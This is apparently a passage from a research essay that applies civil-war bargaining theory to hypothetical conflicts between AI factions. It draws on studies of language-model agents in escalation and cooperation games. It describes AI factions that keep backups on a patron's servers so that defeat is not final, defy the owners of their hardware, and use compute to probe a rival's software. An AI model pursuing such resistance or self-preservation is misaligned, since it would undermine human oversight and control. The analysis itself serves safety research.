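A rival can't watch rented compute arrive the way an army can watch foreign troops cross a border. Goldstein argues that AI strength would be hard to judge even without patrons, because benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of victory, there is no record of earlier conflicts to learn from, and developers have little insight into how their systems will pursue a goal.

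AI systems may also have ways of proving their strength that human rebels lack. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with broadly human capabilities, could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the two sides need to reach a deal. A faction could then show how strong it was without revealing its weak points.

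This works less well for a patron's support. Inspecting a copy of B can reveal what B knows, including any promise it has received, but not whether the firm's managers will keep that promise next month. The patron would have to allow inspection too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also points out that bargaining fails under private information because of the parties' incentives, so greater capability may not fix it. Hidden support therefore looks at least as dangerous among AI factions as in civil wars, unless both the factions and their patrons can disclose their intentions.

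### How quickly support can end

A government that stops sending weapons can't take back the ones it has delivered, but a cloud provider can end a customer's access almost immediately. In the example, a faction that loses access this way loses 30 percentage points overnight instead of 4 a week. Rented compute should therefore make the commitment problem worse than most military aid does. A sudden gain in compute is also dangerous, because it gives the other faction a reason to attack first. Goldstein likewise expects sudden jumps in AI capability to be more dangerous than gradual growth, which leaves more room for bargaining.

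Some kinds of help are even harder to take back than weapons. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) contrasts advanced chips, which export controls can restrict, with openly released models, which nobody can take back. Anyone with suitable hardware and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it. If a patron gave B a better model, B would be stronger for as long as it had the hardware, so it would have less reason to start fighting soon for fear of losing its advantage.

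A fast cut-off could also end a conflict quickly. Najibullah's government in Afghanistan lasted a few months after Soviet supplies stopped, but a faction that ran entirely on its patron's servers would stop running as soon as the patron cut it off. Dependence on rented compute could thus make a conflict more likely to start but easier for the patron to end.

### Compute as fungible aid

Compute seems at least as fungible as the money associated with longer civil wars. A faction could use it to run more copies of itself, look for weaknesses in its rival's software, train a better model or earn money.

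Suppose A knows how much compute B has received but not how B will use it, and thinks B's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. If the two sides' combined losses from fighting are 0.2, B accepts A's best offer only half the time. If the firm supplied a defensive system that put B's chance somewhere between 55 and 65 per cent, A would make an offer that B always accepted.

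A compute provider can measure how much a customer uses and may be able to restrict what it runs, whereas few patrons can control how rebels spend money. The provider could therefore offer compute for defence only and let the rival check. Without such restrictions, the civil war finding on fungible aid should apply at least as strongly to compute. Legal standing is less fungible, because a court ruling is public and grants a specific right.

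### Costs and attitudes to risk

Rebels risk their lives, but an AI faction with backups might lose thousands of running copies and restore them later, so it could lose little by fighting even if no patron funded it. The bargaining range would then be narrow from the start. A backup on a patron's servers would also work like a sanctuary across a border, because defeat would not be final. Low losses and protected backups would both make a long conflict more likely, although a fight that wrecked chips and power lines would still destroy what the factions wanted to control.

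Goldstein adds that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. Human enemies can limit a war by sparing each other's cities, but people would have nothing equivalent to spare in a war with AI. This seems less of a problem between two AI factions, which could agree to spare each other's backups or power supplies.

The effect of risk preferences is harder to predict. Kydd's argument about balances of power depends on rebel leaders who like to gamble, and AI systems may not share that preference. Clifton describes how training could produce agents prone to conflict. If developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by harming an opponent even if this lowers its own score, which favours spite. Nobody knows whether the systems in a future conflict would have either preference.

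### Conflicts that end before a second patron arrives

Rival patrons can prolong a conflict only if the second intervenes before the conflict ends. Hammond and colleagues use the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010 to show how automated systems can act too fast for people to keep up. Shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms made the fall worse, although later studies concluded that they did not cause it.

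Suppose a conflict fought through software has a 10 per cent chance of ending each hour. If the second patron's managers need a day to decide, only 8 per cent of such conflicts will still be going on when they act. If the patron delegates the decision to an AI system that responds in an hour, 90 per cent will still be going on. The finding about rival patrons therefore applies less to fast conflicts, unless the patrons are equally fast or have promised support in advance.

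An automated patron might also choose its conflicts differently. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) gave a model 640 scenarios, 100 times each, and asked it whether to launch a military intervention. The strongest predictors of intervention were domestic support and the probability of victory. Backing likely winners would tend to shorten conflicts, while rescuing likely losers would tend to prolong them. However, the scenarios were about states, and a model's answers may not predict what it would do with its own resources.

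*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that in human wars that use AI, autonomous systems and shorter decision times make it harder for patrons to deny involvement and to restrain the forces they back. But a dispute among AI factions over chip supplies, electricity contracts or legal rights would move only as fast as factories, utilities and courts, which would give a second patron plenty of time to intervene.

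### Settlement without disarmament

In Walter's account, civil wars are so hard to end by agreement because the sides have to disarm. AI factions might be able to settle without disarming. Clifton suggests that two AGIs could build a successor system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. They could also hold a lottery with the same odds as a fight and bind themselves to accept the result.

Clifton gives three reasons why this may fail. A faction that spends time building a trustworthy successor may fall behind its rival, and AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they know how to build such successors. These two problems apply mainly early in the development of AGI. The third is that some systems may be too complex for anyone to verify what they would do.

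Better ways to make binding commitments could also cause conflicts. If A binds itself to accept no less than 0.7 and B to accept no less than 0.5, they will fight even though each keeps its word. Hammond and colleagues add that the same ability makes threats more believable, which helps extortion as well as cooperation.

Experiments suggest that language models cooperate more when something enforces their agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games in which each player gains by letting the others down. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the average result was 0.07 without enforcement, 0.70 when players could hand their decisions to a mediator, and 0.80 when they could sign binding contracts. When players had no contract or mediator but met the same partner repeatedly, the average was 0.59. It was only between 0.23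 and 0.32 when they changed partners every round and could see each new partner's past behaviour.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) also found that contracts could improve cooperation in a board game where two agents needed each other's chips to reach a goal. Wyse and colleagues note that people can create and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent's promise may have no stable reputation behind it.

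In these experiments, the game's software enforced the contracts. Two factions in a real conflict would need an enforcer that both trusted and neither could disable. A firm that supplied compute to both might be able to enforce a deal, since it could cut off whichever faction broke it. The firm would meet Walter's requirement that a guarantor be able to punish violations, unless it favoured one side. The deal would also have to bind any other patrons, who could otherwise strengthen their own side after the signing. Reliable enforcement would make the commitment problem much less of an obstacle than it is in civil wars, but without it AI factions would have the same reasons as rebels to distrust a settlement.

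### Doubts about the analogy

A sceptic can object that if the hardware's owners can switch off both factions, the owners are in charge and calling them patrons is misleading. The real dispute may then be between two firms or two states. The analogy works only if the factions depend on outsiders for some resources but can still defy them.

The factions would also have to be reasonably well matched. Goldstein restricts the bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human levels of power, because a much stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting and so has little reason to bargain. Rapid progress could give one AI faction that kind of lead over another.

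Similar AI systems might also cooperate more readily than human enemies. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument from decision theory that an agent facing a near copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice, and so should cooperate. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows little sign of this. Chupilkin ran separate sets of games with each of four language models, in which agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. An attack ended the game, and 65 per cent of games between two agents ended that way. The share fell to 42.5 per cent when the agents could send each other public messages, and rose to 100 per cent when they knew the game would last exactly ten rounds.

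With three agents, 81.3 per cent of games ended in an attack. We can infer little about patrons from this, because the third agent was another possible attacker and did not back either of the others. If every agent had the same independent chance of attacking, adding a third would by itself raise the share of games ending in an attack from 65 per cent with two agents to about 79 per cent.

Other simulations have included outside parties. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), nations run by AI could supply weapons to one another and were told that this might provoke the recipient's enemies. The six fictional nations in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) represented different kinds of actor, such as a neutral mediator or a cautious ally. These simulations were designed to study escalation and legal risk, not how a patron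 changes the length of a conflict.

Researchers could test that by randomly giving one of two agents a patron and varying whether its opponent knows. Random assignment would remove the selection effect that makes civil war data hard to interpret, but the results would apply only to the models and the game in the experiment.
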